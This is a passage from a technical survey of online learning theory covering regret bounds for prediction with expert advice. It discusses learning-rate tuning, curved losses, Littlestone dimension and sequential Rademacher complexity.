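The minimax regret is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Shtarkov's forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and, if heads comes up, 0.8 on the second. The last column shows a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and gives heads a probability of 2/3 after a first head. The Bayesian's regret is ln 1.5, or 0.41, when the tosses differ, but ln 3, or 1.10, when they agree.

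The optimal forecasts depend on the horizon. The forecast after a first head is 0.8 in a game of two tosses and 0.795 in a game of three. Computing the forecasts requires summing over all possible continuations, which becomes impractical for most classes as T grows. A Bayesian mixture does not need to know T and is usually easier to compute. Its regret against N experts is at most ln N if it starts with equal weights, but Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that for some simple finite classes a mixture does much worse than Shtarkov's forecaster.

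For the coin experts, minimax regret grows like (1/2) ln T and is about 4.8 after 10,000 tosses. In general, each free parameter of a well-behaved class adds about (1/2) ln T. Under the losses considered earlier, a regret of 40 over 10,000 rounds can be unavoidable even with two experts. Regret is smaller here because the logarithm is curved, and other curved loss functions have a similar advantage.

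### Alternating regret

A bound that doesn't grow with T is also possible for ordinary experts with linear losses if one changes the definition of regret. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization*, evaluates every loss vector twice, once with the probabilities p_t that the learner chose before seeing it and once with the next probabilities, p_{t+1}, chosen afterwards:

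alternating regret = Σ_t Σ_i [p_t(i) + p_{t+1}(i)] ℓ_t(i) − 2 min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i).

Alternating regret comes from games in which two players take turns, so each strategy is played against both the opponent's last move and the next one. When both players have low alternating regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

Coin-flip losses are harmless under this measure. After each round, the learner can move all its probability to an expert whose loss in that round was 0. This makes the second evaluation 0 and does not change the expected loss on the next round's coins.

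Zhang proves that the minimax alternating regret is of order ln N, whatever the number of rounds. For the lower bound, losses lie between −1 and 1, and the adversary secretly chooses half of the experts, then half of those, and so on until one is left. In each round, the remaining experts have loss −1 and the others have loss 1. The learner cannot tell which half will be chosen next, so each halving adds at least 1 to its expected alternating regret. With eight experts, this regret is at least 3.

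The matching upper bound comes from a modified exponential weights procedure. Before each round, the procedure shifts some probability towards experts that did better than average in the last round, and makes a small correction for losses far from the average. Its learning rate is fixed at 1/10. The best earlier bound grew like the cube root of T. Zhang mentions a concurrent paper with the same rates.

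The result is compatible with the √(T ln N / 2) lower bound. That coin-flip bound still holds for a learner whose decisions count only once, before the outcome is known, because such a learner gets no credit for the second evaluation.

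## Paying less on easier sequences: tuning and curved losses

With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the minimax regret lies between 81 and 107, but few real sequences are as hard as the worst case. One expert may be right nearly all the time, many experts may be equally good, or the losses may come from a stable random process. The loss function can also help if it penalizes large errors much more than small ones. A learner can get lower regret in all these cases and still keep a guarantee for hard sequences, mainly by choosing the learning rate well. The rate √(8 ln N / T) is poorly suited to this and requires the learner to know T.

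### An unknown horizon

The simplest way to handle an unknown T is to restart. The learner runs exponential weights for one round, then for two, four, eight and so on, starting each period with equal weights and a rate tuned to the period's length. The bounds for the periods form a geometric series whose sum is at most √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.41, times the bound for a known horizon. This *doubling trick* works with any procedure that has a bound for each fixed T, but the learner discards everything it has learned at each restart.

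A rate that falls over time costs less. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, use η_t = 2√(ln N / t) in round t. To see what this guarantees, let L_t(i) be expert i's total loss after t rounds and define

Φ_t(η) = −(1/η) ln[(1/N) Σ_i exp(−η L_t(i))].

This is a soft minimum of the experts' totals. It is at most the smallest total plus (ln N)/η, and it rises towards the average of the totals as η falls. The Hoeffding step in the earlier proof shows that the learner's expected loss in round t is at most Φ_t(η_t) − Φ_{t−1}(η_t) + η_t/8. Because the rate has fallen since the previous round, Φ_{t−1}(η_t) is at least Φ_{t−1}(η_{t−1}), so the sum over all rounds telescopes:

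regret ≤ (ln N)/η_T + (1/8) Σ_t η_t.

With η_t = 2√(ln N / t), each of the two terms is at most ½√(T ln N). The bound is therefore √(T ln N) for every T at once, which is √2 times the bound for a known horizon.

| Guaranteed regret after 10,000 rounds | 2 experts | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, known horizon | 59 | 107 |
| Exponential weights, falling rate | 83 | 152 |
| Exponential weights, doubling trick | 201 | 366 |
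| Best possible, known horizon | 40 | 81 to 107 |
| Best possible, unknown horizon | 65 | not known |

The 65 comes from *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020), which solves the two-expert game where regret must stay below a multiple of √t at every time t. The smallest possible multiple is γ/2, or about 0.653, where γ ≈ 1.307 is a constant from the theory of Brownian motion. Not knowing the horizon thus raises the minimax regret by 64%.

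The adversary has an advantage because it can choose when to stop. Suppose it tosses a single coin per round, as in the game with a known horizon, but ends the game when the experts' totals are far apart relative to √t. The expected regret is again half the expected distance between the totals. Burgess Davis had proved that for a random walk this expected distance is at most γ times the expected value of √t at the stopping time, and that γ is the smallest constant for which this holds.

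The optimal learner puts less weight on small leads than exponential weights does, and more on large ones. In the limit of many rounds, if one expert trails by g, the learner follows it with probability

(1/2)[1 − erfi(g/√(2t)) / erfi(γ/√2)],

where erfi(x) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(z²) from 0 to x. After 10,000 rounds, an expert with a lead of 50 gets probability 0.65, compared with 0.70 under exponential weights with the falling rate. Once the lead exceeds γ√t, here about 131, the learner abandons the trailing expert altogether, while exponential weights still gives it 10%.

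For a known horizon, *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives a procedure with regret of at most √(T/(2π)) + 1.3 for losses anywhere in [0,1], only slightly more than Cover's value. For many experts, the best anytime constant is unknown. Harvey and colleagues conjecture that for large N it is the same as with a known horizon, √(1/2) times √(t ln N). They also found that watching the learner's draws does help an adversary that can use them to decide when to stop. Such an adversary can wait for the learner to have a run of bad luck, and so force realised regret that exceeds √t by a factor of order √(ln ln t).

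### When the best expert rarely errs

The term ηT/8 in the basic bound charges the learner for every round, including rounds in which nobody loses anything. A different inequality ties the charge to the losses. For x between 0 and 1, the convex function exp(−ηx) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so exp(−ηx) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η))x. Averaging over the experts shows that in a round with expected loss m_t the total weight shrinks at least by the factor exp(−(1 − e^(−η))m_t). Combining this with the earlier lower bound on the final weight, exp(−ηL\*), gives

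learner's expected loss ≤ (ηL\* + ln N)/(1 − e^(−η)).

The horizon has dropped out. With η = ln(1 + √(2 ln N / L\*)), the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(2L\* ln N) + ln N.

If the best of ten experts loses 100 in total, η is about 0.19 and the regret is at most about 24, whether the game lasts 1,000 rounds or a million. Over 10,000 rounds, this *small-loss bound* is lower than the worst-case bound of 107 when L\* is below about 2,400, about a quarter of the rounds, so it doesn't help if the best expert errs half the time.

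The learner does not know L\* in advance, but it can let η depend on the current leader's loss instead. This doubles the leading term, to about 43 in the example, and adds a multiple of ln N.

### A rate that sets itself

A sequence can be easy even when losses are large. If all experts lose 1 in the same round, L\* rises, but the learner could not have done better and its probabilities do not change. Difficulty depends on the variance v_t of the loss in round t when an expert is drawn from the learner's own distribution p_t. This variance is zero when the experts all lose the same amount, and at most 0.01 when the learner has 99% of its probability on one expert.

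Replacing Hoeffding's lemma with Bennett's inequality, which takes the variance into account, gives for every η up to 1

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηV,

where V is the sum of the v_t. If V is 100 and there are ten experts, the best rate is √(ln N / V), about 0.15, and the bound is 2√(V ln N), about 30. However, V depends on the probabilities, which depend on η, so the learner cannot work out the best rate beforehand.

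AdaHedge, which de Rooij and co-authors published in 2014, gets round this by measuring the cost as it arises. After each round the learner computes the gap

δ_t = Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i) + (1/η_t) ln Σ_i p_t(i) exp(−η_t ℓ_t(i)),

which is exactly what Hoeffding's lemma bounds by η_t/8. Let D_t be the sum of the gaps so far. The telescoping argument now gives regret of at most (ln N)/η_T + D_T. The first term falls as the rate rises and the second grows, so AdaHedge keeps them level by setting η_t = (ln N)/D_{t−1}. The regret is then at most 2D_T.

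For a small rate, δ_t is about η_t v_t/2. Substituting the rule for η_t shows that the square of D_t rises by about v_t ln N per round, so D_T is close to √(V ln N), plus a multiple of ln N from the early rounds when the rate is high. V is at most T/4, so in the worst case the leading term of the regret bound is √(T ln N), the same as for the falling rate. Multiplying all losses by a constant divides the rate by that constant and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the learner does not need to know the range of the losses.

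### When many experts are good

The ln N in all these bounds reflects the difficulty of finding one good expert among N. If a tenth of a million experts are good, finding one should be no harder than finding the best of ten. The proof supports this because the total weight is at least the combined weight of the good experts. If a fraction ε of the experts each lose no more than L_ε, then ln(1/ε) replaces ln N in the bound on the learner's excess over L_ε. With ε = 0.1 and a rate tuned to it, the learner's loss over 10,000 rounds exceeds L_ε by at most 107, compared with 263 in the ordinary bound for a million experts.

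Tuning to ε again requires knowledge that the learner lacks. Chernov and Vovk (2010), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, construct a procedure for which

learner's loss ≤ L_ε + 2√(T ln(1/ε)) + 7√T

holds for every ε and T simultaneously. They call 1/ε the effective number of experts. Adding a thousand copies of every expert to the list leaves it unchanged. An earlier procedure, NormalHedge, had a similar guarantee with an additional term that grows like ln² N, whereas N does not appear in this bound at all.

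The constants are large, though. For ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,003, while exponential weights with the falling rate guarantees regret of at most 372 against the best of a million experts. The new bound is smaller only if the number of experts exceeds about 10^44, so it is useful mainly for enormous or infinite collections.

### Curved losses

So far the regret bound has grown with T unless the sequence was easy. For some loss functions, the bound does not grow with T, whatever the sequence. Suppose the learner and the experts forecast an outcome y that is 0 or 1, and λ(p, y) is the loss of forecast p. Vovk's aggregating algorithm keeps the usual exponential weights but uses them differently.

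1. For each possible outcome y, compute the exponential average of the experts' losses, A(y) = −(1/η) ln Σ_i p_t(i) exp(−η λ(x_i, y)), where x_i is expert i's forecast.
2. Announce a single forecast p with λ(p, y) ≤ A(y) for both outcomes.
3. After seeing the outcome, update the weights.

A loss is *mixable* if, for some η, step 2 is always possible. The proof of the regret bound then takes two lines. A(y) for the actual outcome is −1/η times the logarithm of the factor by which the total weight shrinks. Adding up the rounds, the learner loses at most −(1/η) ln(W_{T+1}/N), and since W_{T+1} is at least exp(−ηL\*),

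regret ≤ (ln N)/η.

The term ηT/8 disappears because it came from the gap between the ordinary average of the experts' losses and their exponential average, and here the learner's loss is already below the exponential average.

Suppose two experts have equal weights, one forecasting 0 and the other 1, under square loss, (p − y)². Following one of them at random gives an average loss of 1/2. With η = 2, A(y) is 0.283 for both outcomes. Forecasting 1/2 gives a loss of only 0.25, so it satisfies step 2, as does any forecast between 0.468 and 0.532. With η = 3, A(y) would be 0.215 and no forecast would satisfy step 2.

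Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice*, give a formula for the smallest constant c = 1/η. Write f(z) for the loss of forecast z when the outcome is 0, and g(z) for its loss when the outcome is 1. Then c is the largest value, over z between 0 and 1, of

[f′(z) g′(z)² − g′(z) f′(z)²] / [f′(z) g″(z) − g′(z) f″(z)].

For square loss this ratio is 2z(1 − z), which has a maximum of 1/2. For logarithmic loss it is 1 everywhere, and the forecast in step 2 is the Bayesian mixture. For Hellinger loss, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, the maximum ratio is between these two values.

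| Loss | c | Regret bound, 10 experts | Regret bound, 1,000,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2.30 | 13.8 |
| Hellinger | 0.71 | 1.63 | 9.8 |
| Square | 1/2 | 1.15 | 6.9 |
| Absolute | infinite | none | none |

If the three weather forecasters of the first example were scored by square loss, the learner's regret would never exceed 0.55, however many days it played. Haussler and colleagues also prove that no procedure can improve on c when N and T are both large. Their journal version, *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (1998), extends the bounds for square and logarithmic loss to outcomes anywhere in [0,1]. For outcomes in an interval of width B, the square-loss bound is multiplied by B². If the learner announces the weighted average of the forecasts, this proof requires the lower rate η = 1/2 under square loss, which raises the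 bound for ten experts from 1.15 to 4.6.

Absolute loss, |p − y|, has no curvature, so both second derivatives in the formula are zero and c is infinite. In the two-expert example, the exponential average of the losses 0 and 1 is below 1/2 for every positive η, but any forecast p has a loss of at least 1/2 on one of the two outcomes. The earlier coin-flip argument for two constant experts therefore applies, and regret of order √T is unavoidable. Under square loss, these experts lose 1/2 per round on average, while a forecast of 1/2 loses 1/4, and the better expert rarely closes that gap by chance.

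The same obstacle arises whenever a learner has to pick one expert at random, because its expected loss is linear in the probabilities. Constant regret therefore requires both a curved loss and decisions that the learner can blend.

### Are worst-case procedures too cautious?

A procedure designed for an adversary may be slow to favor a good expert when the data look random rather than adversarial. The natural test uses loss vectors that are independent and identically distributed over time, with one expert whose expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least Δ. Following the leader does well in this setting. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a study of macroeconomic forecasting, bounds the expected regret of following the leader by 2 + (2 ln N + 4)/Δ² for independent losses, however long the game lasts, and gives conditions under which 1/Δ replaces 1/Δ².

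The objection is correct for exponential weights with a constant rate. In the earlier example with one perfect expert and nine that always lose 1, tuning the rate to a million rounds instead of 10,000 raises the learner's loss from about 54 to about 540. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the constant rate and the doubling trick both have regret of order √(T ln N) on very easy sequences of this kind.

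With the falling rate 2√(ln N / t), the learner loses about 1.8 in the same example. On independent losses with gap Δ, Mourtada and Gaïffas bound its expected regret against the expert with the lowest expected loss by

(4 ln N + 25)/Δ,

and they show that every procedure has regret of at least (ln N)/(256Δ) on some such process. The proof divides the game in two. For a time of order (ln N)/Δ², noise hides the best expert, and the worst-case bound limits the damage. After that, the best expert very probably leads by at least Δt/2. Its lead times the learning rate is then at least Δ√(t ln N), which keeps growing although the rate itself falls, and the other experts' probabilities vanish quickly enough for their total cost to be finite.

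Because of the constant 25, this bound helps only in long games. For ten experts and Δ = 0.1 it is 342, which is below the worst-case bound √(T ln N) only after about 51,000 rounds. The actual regret can be much smaller. In a simulation with ten experts, one of which erred 30% of the time, two 40% and seven 50%, the falling rate's regret levelled off at a small value, close to the regret of AdaHedge and of following the leader. The constant rate and the doubling trick did clearly worse. Mourtada and Gaïffas conclude that the falling rate is preferable to the constant rate even when T is known, although its worst-case bound is √2 times as large.

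A bound similar to theirs holds without independence, on any sequence in which one expert leads every other by at least Δt from some round onwards.

The falling rate still causes unnecessary regret when two experts differ rarely but consistently. Suppose two forecasters disagree on one day in a hundred, and the same one is right every time. The average gap between them is only 0.01, so the learner takes a long time to rely on the better one, and its regret over 10,000 days is roughly 25. This delay is unnecessary because the difference between the forecasters contains no noise. AdaHedge lowers its rate only on days when they disagree, and its regret is about 0.8. Mourtada and Gaïffas construct examples of this kind in which the falling rate has regret of order √(T ln N), while procedures with suitable variance bounds have regret of order ln N.

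Real data may be neither independent nor hostile. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, let the distribution of the losses change arbitrarily from round to round within a fixed set that the learner does not know. Under some distribution in the set, each of N₀ experts is the best, and the others are always worse than the best of these by at least Δ. The smallest achievable regret is then of order

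√(T ln N₀) + (ln N)/Δ.

If only two of a thousand experts are ever in contention, the first term is 83 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 263 for √(T ln N), ignoring constants. The standard falling rate does not achieve this because it is too high for two experts, so the learner reacts too much to noise. Bilodeau and colleagues replace ln N in the rate with the entropy of the learner's current probabilities, which falls as the learner rules out experts. Combining this procedure with the standard one gives the best possible order of regret for every N₀.

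### The price of having both

Most of these results leave constant factors unspecified. Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu (2024), in *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning*, ask exactly how much extra regret a procedure must incur to have a guarantee that holds on every sequence. They want its regret to be within a fixed factor of the smaller of two quantities, the regret of following the leader on that sequence and the worst-case bound g of some safe procedure.

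Their solution is to follow the leader while keeping a running total of the regret from doing so. In each round, this regret rises by the old leader's total loss after the round minus the new leader's. The increase is never negative, and the learner can compute it immediately. When the running total exceeds g, the learner discards the past losses and uses the safe procedure for the rest of the game. If the learner never switches, its regret is exactly that of following the leader. If it does switch, its regret is at most g + 1 before the switch and g after it. In both cases, its regret is at most twice the smaller of g and the regret of following the leader, plus 1.

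This is the problem of a skier who can rent skis by the day or buy them, and does not know how long the season will last. Randomising the time of the switch helps here too. If the learner draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and switches when the account exceeds g ln(1 + (e − 1)U), the factor falls from 2 to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and g = 107, the expected regret is at most about 171 on every sequence, and at most 9 on any sequence where following the leader has regret of 5.

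Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no procedure can bring the factor below 1.43, even for two constant experts with Cover's optimal strategy as the safe procedure. They note that treating the two procedures as experts and competing with the smaller of their losses would not work, because the regret from combining them can grow with T and far exceed a benchmark of 5.

De Rooij and co-authors' earlier FlipFlop procedure alternates between following the leader and exponential weights. Its factor is 5.64, but its safe benchmark is a small-loss bound, which can be far below g. Banerjee and colleagues also have a small-loss version, with a factor of 2 and a benchmark of 10√(2L\* ln N). That benchmark is about 215 for ten experts and L\* = 100, so the advantage is mostly theoretical on sequences of this length.

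### Losses without a fixed limit

AdaHedge does not require the range of the losses as an input, but its regret bound includes a term for the largest loss that occurs. In *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) show that this seemingly minor term can exceed all the others when losses are occasionally extreme, as financial returns are. They assume only that the expected square of each loss is at most θ, and their procedures do not require θ as an input. These procedures guarantee regret of order √(θT ln N) in general and θ ln(NT)/Δ for independent losses with a gap Δ.

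Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, relax the assumption further. They require only that, given the past, the expected value of |loss|^(1+a) is at most θ, for some a between 0 and 1. The distributions may otherwise change arbitrarily. They prove that the minimax regret is of order

(θT)^(1/(1+a)) (ln N)^(a/(1+a)).

For a = 1 this is √(θT ln N). For a = 1/2, regret grows like T^(2/3), so a game that is a hundred times longer has about 22 times the regret, compared with ten times for a = 1.

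Moulin and colleagues' procedures do poorly in this setting because a single huge loss inflates their estimate of the scale and makes all later updates too small. For a = 1/2, ignoring logarithms, this can multiply the regret by about the sixth root of N, or ten for a million experts. Shibukawa and Ito estimate the scale with the function min(x²/s, |x|), where s is the current scale. This function grows only linearly for large x, so a rare huge loss inflates the estimate less.

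Their first procedure attains the minimax order without knowing a or θ, but comes with no better bound for losses with a gap. The second procedure also needs neither parameter and is near-optimal in both situations, with ln(NT) in place of ln N. The third removes the extra logarithm and is optimal in both, but the learner must know a and θ in advance.

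## Infinite comparison classes: which can be competed with

Most of the regret bounds so far contain ln N, so they guarantee nothing when the comparison class is infinite. Some infinite classes are still easy to compete with. Under logarithmic loss, for example, the minimax regret against the class of all coin biases is only about 4.8 after 10,000 tosses. The learner cannot compete with other infinite classes, including one of the simplest in statistics.

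Suppose in each round the learner sees an input x_t between 0 and 1 and predicts a label y_t, which is 0 or 1. Each error adds 1 to the loss. The experts are the *threshold rules*, one for each θ in [0,1]. Rule θ predicts 1 if x_t ≤ θ and 0 otherwise.

An adversary can defeat any learner by bisecting the interval. In each round, it presents the midpoint of the interval of thresholds that fit all the labels so far, and tosses a fair coin to choose the new label. The first input is 0.5. If its label is 1, only thresholds of at least 0.5 still fit, and the next input is 0.75. If its label is 0, only thresholds below 0.5 fit, and the next input is 0.25. Any learner errs half the time on average, while some thresholds fit every label, so the expected regret after 10,000 rounds is 5,000.

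A fine grid of thresholds doesn't help, because the adversary soon places every input between two neighbouring grid points. But the attack needs inputs of unlimited precision. If inputs have six decimal places, only about a million threshold rules differ in their predictions, and the bisection ends after about 20 rounds.

The same class would be easy if the inputs were independent. Suppose they are drawn independently from a continuous distribution and one threshold labels every input correctly. The learner can use the largest input labeled 1 so far as its threshold. It then errs only when a new input is labeled 1 and exceeds all earlier inputs with that label. Each of the first t inputs is equally likely to be the largest one labeled 1, so the probability of an error in round t is at most 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of errors is at most 9.8.

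For independent data, the relevant measure of a class is its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every pattern of labels. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single input either label but cannot label the smaller of two inputs 0 and the larger 1. Any class with finite VC dimension is learnable from independent data. Rakhlin and colleagues describe thresholds as the standard example of a class that has finite VC dimension but is not learnable against an adversary.

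### The Littlestone dimension

The adversary gains its advantage by choosing each input after seeing the earlier labels. A binary tree describes all its possible choices, with an input at each node and two branches below it for the labels 0 and 1. A class *shatters* the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives all the labels on that path. The threshold rules shatter the depth-2 tree formed by the first two bisections, which has 0.5 at the top.

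| Label of 0.5 | Next input | Its label | A threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |

The *Littlestone dimension* is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. For thresholds it is infinite, because the bisection can go on forever. If all nodes on the same level had to hold the same input, this depth would be the VC dimension, so the Littlestone dimension is at least as large as the VC dimension. A tree of depth d has 2^d paths, each of which needs a different rule, so a class of N rules has Littlestone dimension at most log₂ N.

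An infinite class can have a small Littlestone dimension. Suppose that for every a in [0,1], the class contains a rule that predicts 1 at a and 0 everywhere else. Once some input has the label 1, only one rule is left, so the class cannot shatter a tree of depth 2 and its Littlestone dimension is 1. If one of the rules is perfect, a learner who predicts 0 until the first label of 1 appears, and then follows the remaining rule, makes at most one error.

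Nick Littlestone proved in the 1980s that a similar strategy works for any class of finite dimension d, as long as some rule in the class is perfect. The learner keeps all the rules that fit the labels so far. When a new input arrives, the learner splits these rules by whether they predict 0 or 1, and predicts with the group that has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the whole, because joining their shattered trees under the new input would give a shattered tree one level deeper than that dimension allows. Every error therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least 1, so the learner makes at most d errors. An adversary that walks down a shattered tree and always contradicts the prediction forces d errors from any deterministic learner, so the bound is exact.

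Randomising the predictions can avoid up to half of these errors. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, prove that the smallest expected number of errors is half the largest average depth of a shattered tree. The average is over paths chosen by a coin toss at each node, and the paths may have different lengths. For two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1", the best tree has one node, so the expected number of errors is 1/2. For the single-point rules, the adversary can keep presenting new points until one has the label 1. This takes two rounds on average, so the expected number of errors is 1, the same as without randomising.

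### When no rule is perfect

If every rule in the class makes errors, the learner's regret can grow like √(dT). An adversary can force this with a shattered tree of depth d. It presents the input at the top T/d times with coin-flip labels, moves down the branch of the more frequent label, and repeats this at each level. Each block of T/d rounds is Cover's game with two constant experts, which has a minimax regret of about √(T/(2πd)). One rule in the class matches the majority label in all d blocks, so the regrets add up to √(dT/(2π)). For d = 10 and T = 10,000, this is about 126.

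Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz proved an upper bound in 2009 by replacing the infinite class with a finite list of experts. Each expert runs Littlestone's procedure, reverses its prediction in at most d rounds chosen in advance, and treats its own predictions as the true labels. If the true labels came from a rule f in the class, Littlestone's procedure would err at most d times, so the expert that reverses those predictions agrees with f in every round. For d = 10 and T = 10,000 there are about 3 × 10^33 such experts, and exponential weights over them guarantee regret of at most about 620. The list is too long to use in practice, but the logarithm of its length is about d ln(eT/d), so the regret is of order √(dT ln T).

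*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) closed the remaining gap, a factor of √(ln T), by proving that the best achievable regret is of order √(dT). The proof came out of a question about whether a random sample from a stream still represents the stream when an opponent sees which items are kept and chooses later items accordingly. The sample reliably reflects the frequency of every set in a family exactly when the family has finite Littlestone dimension d, and a sample size of order d/ε² then keeps all the errors below ε.

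As with a finite list of experts, the regret is smaller if the best rule rarely errs. Filmus and colleagues show that if the best rule errs k times, the optimal regret is of order √(kd) + d.

### Swapping the order of play

The Littlestone dimension applies only to binary predictions. Rakhlin and colleagues developed a theory for general classes and bounded losses. It starts from the minimax regret V_T instead of a particular procedure. Let z_t stand for everything the environment chooses in round t, and ℓ(f, z_t) for the loss of rule f.

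In the original game, the learner commits to a distribution first and the adversary responds. The analysis reverses this order, starting with the last round. Letting the adversary randomise its last move doesn't change the value of the game, since the best random choice is no better than the best single choice. The expected regret is then linear in both players' distributions, so von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the value is the same if the adversary announces its distribution first and the learner responds. The same argument applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. The theorem requires some technical conditions, which are easily met when the learner sees x_t first and only chooses a number in a bounded interval.

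Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, give the resulting formula for convex losses, and it also holds for other losses if the learner may randomise:

V_T = max E[ Σ_t min_f E(ℓ(f, z_t) | past) − min_f Σ_t ℓ(f, z_t) ],

where the maximum is over all random processes that could generate z_1, …, z_T, including processes with serial dependence. The first sum is the loss of a learner who knows the process and makes the best decision in every round. The second is the loss of the best rule in hindsight. Regret against arbitrary sequences therefore equals a purely probabilistic quantity, the largest advantage that hindsight can give over full knowledge of the process. If the z_t are independent draws from one distribution, this advantage is the amount by which the best-fitting rule overfits the data.

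### Random signs on a tree

The formula is exact but hard to evaluate, because it ranges over every possible process. Rakhlin and colleagues bound it in four steps.

1. In each round, replace the learner's best response with the rule f that turns out to be best in hindsight. This can only raise the expression. What remains is the largest gap, over all f, between the sum of conditional expected losses and the sum of actual losses.
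2. Replace each conditional expected loss with the loss on a second point z′_t, drawn independently from the same conditional distribution. This can only raise the expression again, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the average.
3. Given the past, exchanging z_t and z′_t does not change their joint distribution, so multiply the difference ℓ(f, z′_t) − ℓ(f, z_t) by a random sign ε_t, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sign also affects later rounds, since it determines which of the two points belongs to the past.
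4. To allow for every such effect, let an adversary choose both points as functions of the earlier signs. Then split the difference into two sums of the same form, which gives a factor of 2.

The points now form a binary tree, with one branch for each sign. The *sequential Rademacher complexity* of a class F is

R_T(F) = (1/T) max E[ max_f Σ_t ε_t f(z_t(ε_1, …, ε_{t−1})) ],

where the outer maximum is over all trees of depth T. It measures how well the class can fit random signs when each point may depend on the earlier signs. The four steps give V_T ≤ 2T R_T for the class of losses ℓ(f, ·). If predictions and outcomes lie between −1 and 1 and the loss is the distance between them, the bound holds for the complexity of the rules themselves, and V_T is also at least T R_T. The complexity then determines the minimax regret to within a factor of 2.

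For thresholds with labels +1 and −1, each path of the bisecting tree has some rule that matches all its signs. The complexity therefore has its largest possible value, 1, and T R_T is 10,000 for a game of 10,000 rounds. If the inputs could not depend on the signs, T R_T would be only about 159, because a threshold could then fit only a pattern that switches once along the line, and random signs rarely form such a pattern.

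For N experts with losses in [0,1], the complexity is at most √(ln N / (2T)), so regret is at most √(2T ln N). This is exactly twice the bound for exponential weights. The factor of 2 comes from step 4.

Rakhlin and colleagues also prove that a class of real-valued rules is learnable under absolute loss exactly when its complexity goes to zero as T grows. Equivalently, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension for every margin, in a version of the dimension where the rules must pass above or below a chosen level by that margin at every node.

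Replacing the jump in each threshold rule with a steep ramp is enough to meet the condition. Suppose each rule's forecast falls from 1 to 0 over an interval of length 0.01. Shifting the ramp by 0.00001 then changes no forecast by more than 0.001. Every ramp is within 0.00001 of one of 50,000 evenly spaced ramps, so using only these adds at most 10 to the regret over 10,000 rounds. Exponential weights over the 50,000 ramps add at most 233. The total regret is therefore at most 243, far below the 5,000 for thresholds, even though a ramp rule plotted on [0,1] looks almost like a step.

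We can bound the complexity of a complicated class by building it from simpler ones. Averaging the members of a class does not raise its complexity, and applying a smooth enough function to them raises it by at most a factor of order (ln T)^(3/2). Rakhlin and colleagues used these rules to prove that neural networks with bounded weights are learnable against an adversary, though they knew of no algorithm that achieved this at the time.

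### From a bound to a procedure

The argument proves that a good procedure exists but does not show how to construct one. After the swap, the learner responds to a distribution that the adversary has announced, but a real learner does not know this distribution.

An earlier result gives both the exact minimax regret and a procedure in a special case. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, consider *static experts*, whose forecasts may change from round to round but never depend on past outcomes. The outcomes are 0 or 1 and the loss is the distance from the forecast. If f_t is expert f's forecast in round t, then

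V_T = E[ max_f Σ_t (1/2 − f_t) ε_t ],

with independent random signs and no tree, because the outcomes cannot change a static expert's advice. The formula holds for infinite classes too. For example, if the class contains every sequence of forecasts that only rises or only falls, V_T is at most of order √(T ln T). Replacing this class with a finite grid of similar experts would give a bound of order T^(2/3).

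The optimal procedure, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit to Chung, averages over imagined futures. Before each round, suppose that fair coin tosses will decide all the outcomes after this one. Let A₀ be the best expert's average final loss if the next outcome is 0, and A₁ the same quantity if it is 1. The learner then announces the probability

p = (1 + A₀ − A₁)/2

that the next outcome is 1. With this choice the regret is the same on every sequence. For the two constant experts, the procedure is Cover's.

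The average is over 2^(T−t) futures, but the learner can instead draw a new random future in each round and compute p from it alone. The expected loss is the same because the loss is linear in p, and the learner has to find the best expert only twice per round. If the experts use past outcomes, though, changing the next outcome can change all their later advice. A₀ and A₁ may then differ by more than 1, and the formula may give a p outside [0, 1].

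*Relaxations* extend this idea to other classes. A relaxation is a function Rel of the history that satisfies two conditions. After the last round, Rel must be at least the negative of the best expert's total loss. In every round, the learner must have a distribution for which the expected loss in that round plus the new value of Rel is at most the old value, whatever the adversary does. A learner who always plays such a distribution has regret of at most the starting value of Rel, because the inequalities telescope when summed over the rounds.

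Exponential weights come from the relaxation

Rel = (1/η) ln Σ_i exp(−η L_t(i)) + η(T − t)/8,

where L_t(i) is expert i's total loss after t rounds. Its starting value is (ln N)/η + ηT/8, the familiar regret bound. Chung's procedure comes from (T − t)/2 minus the best expert's average final loss over random futures. Rakhlin and colleagues point to work from 2012 that develops this approach in general. A version of the sequential Rademacher complexity that takes the history into account always satisfies both conditions, but computing it means searching over all trees. In practice, the work lies in finding an upper bound that is easy to compute and still satisfies the second condition.

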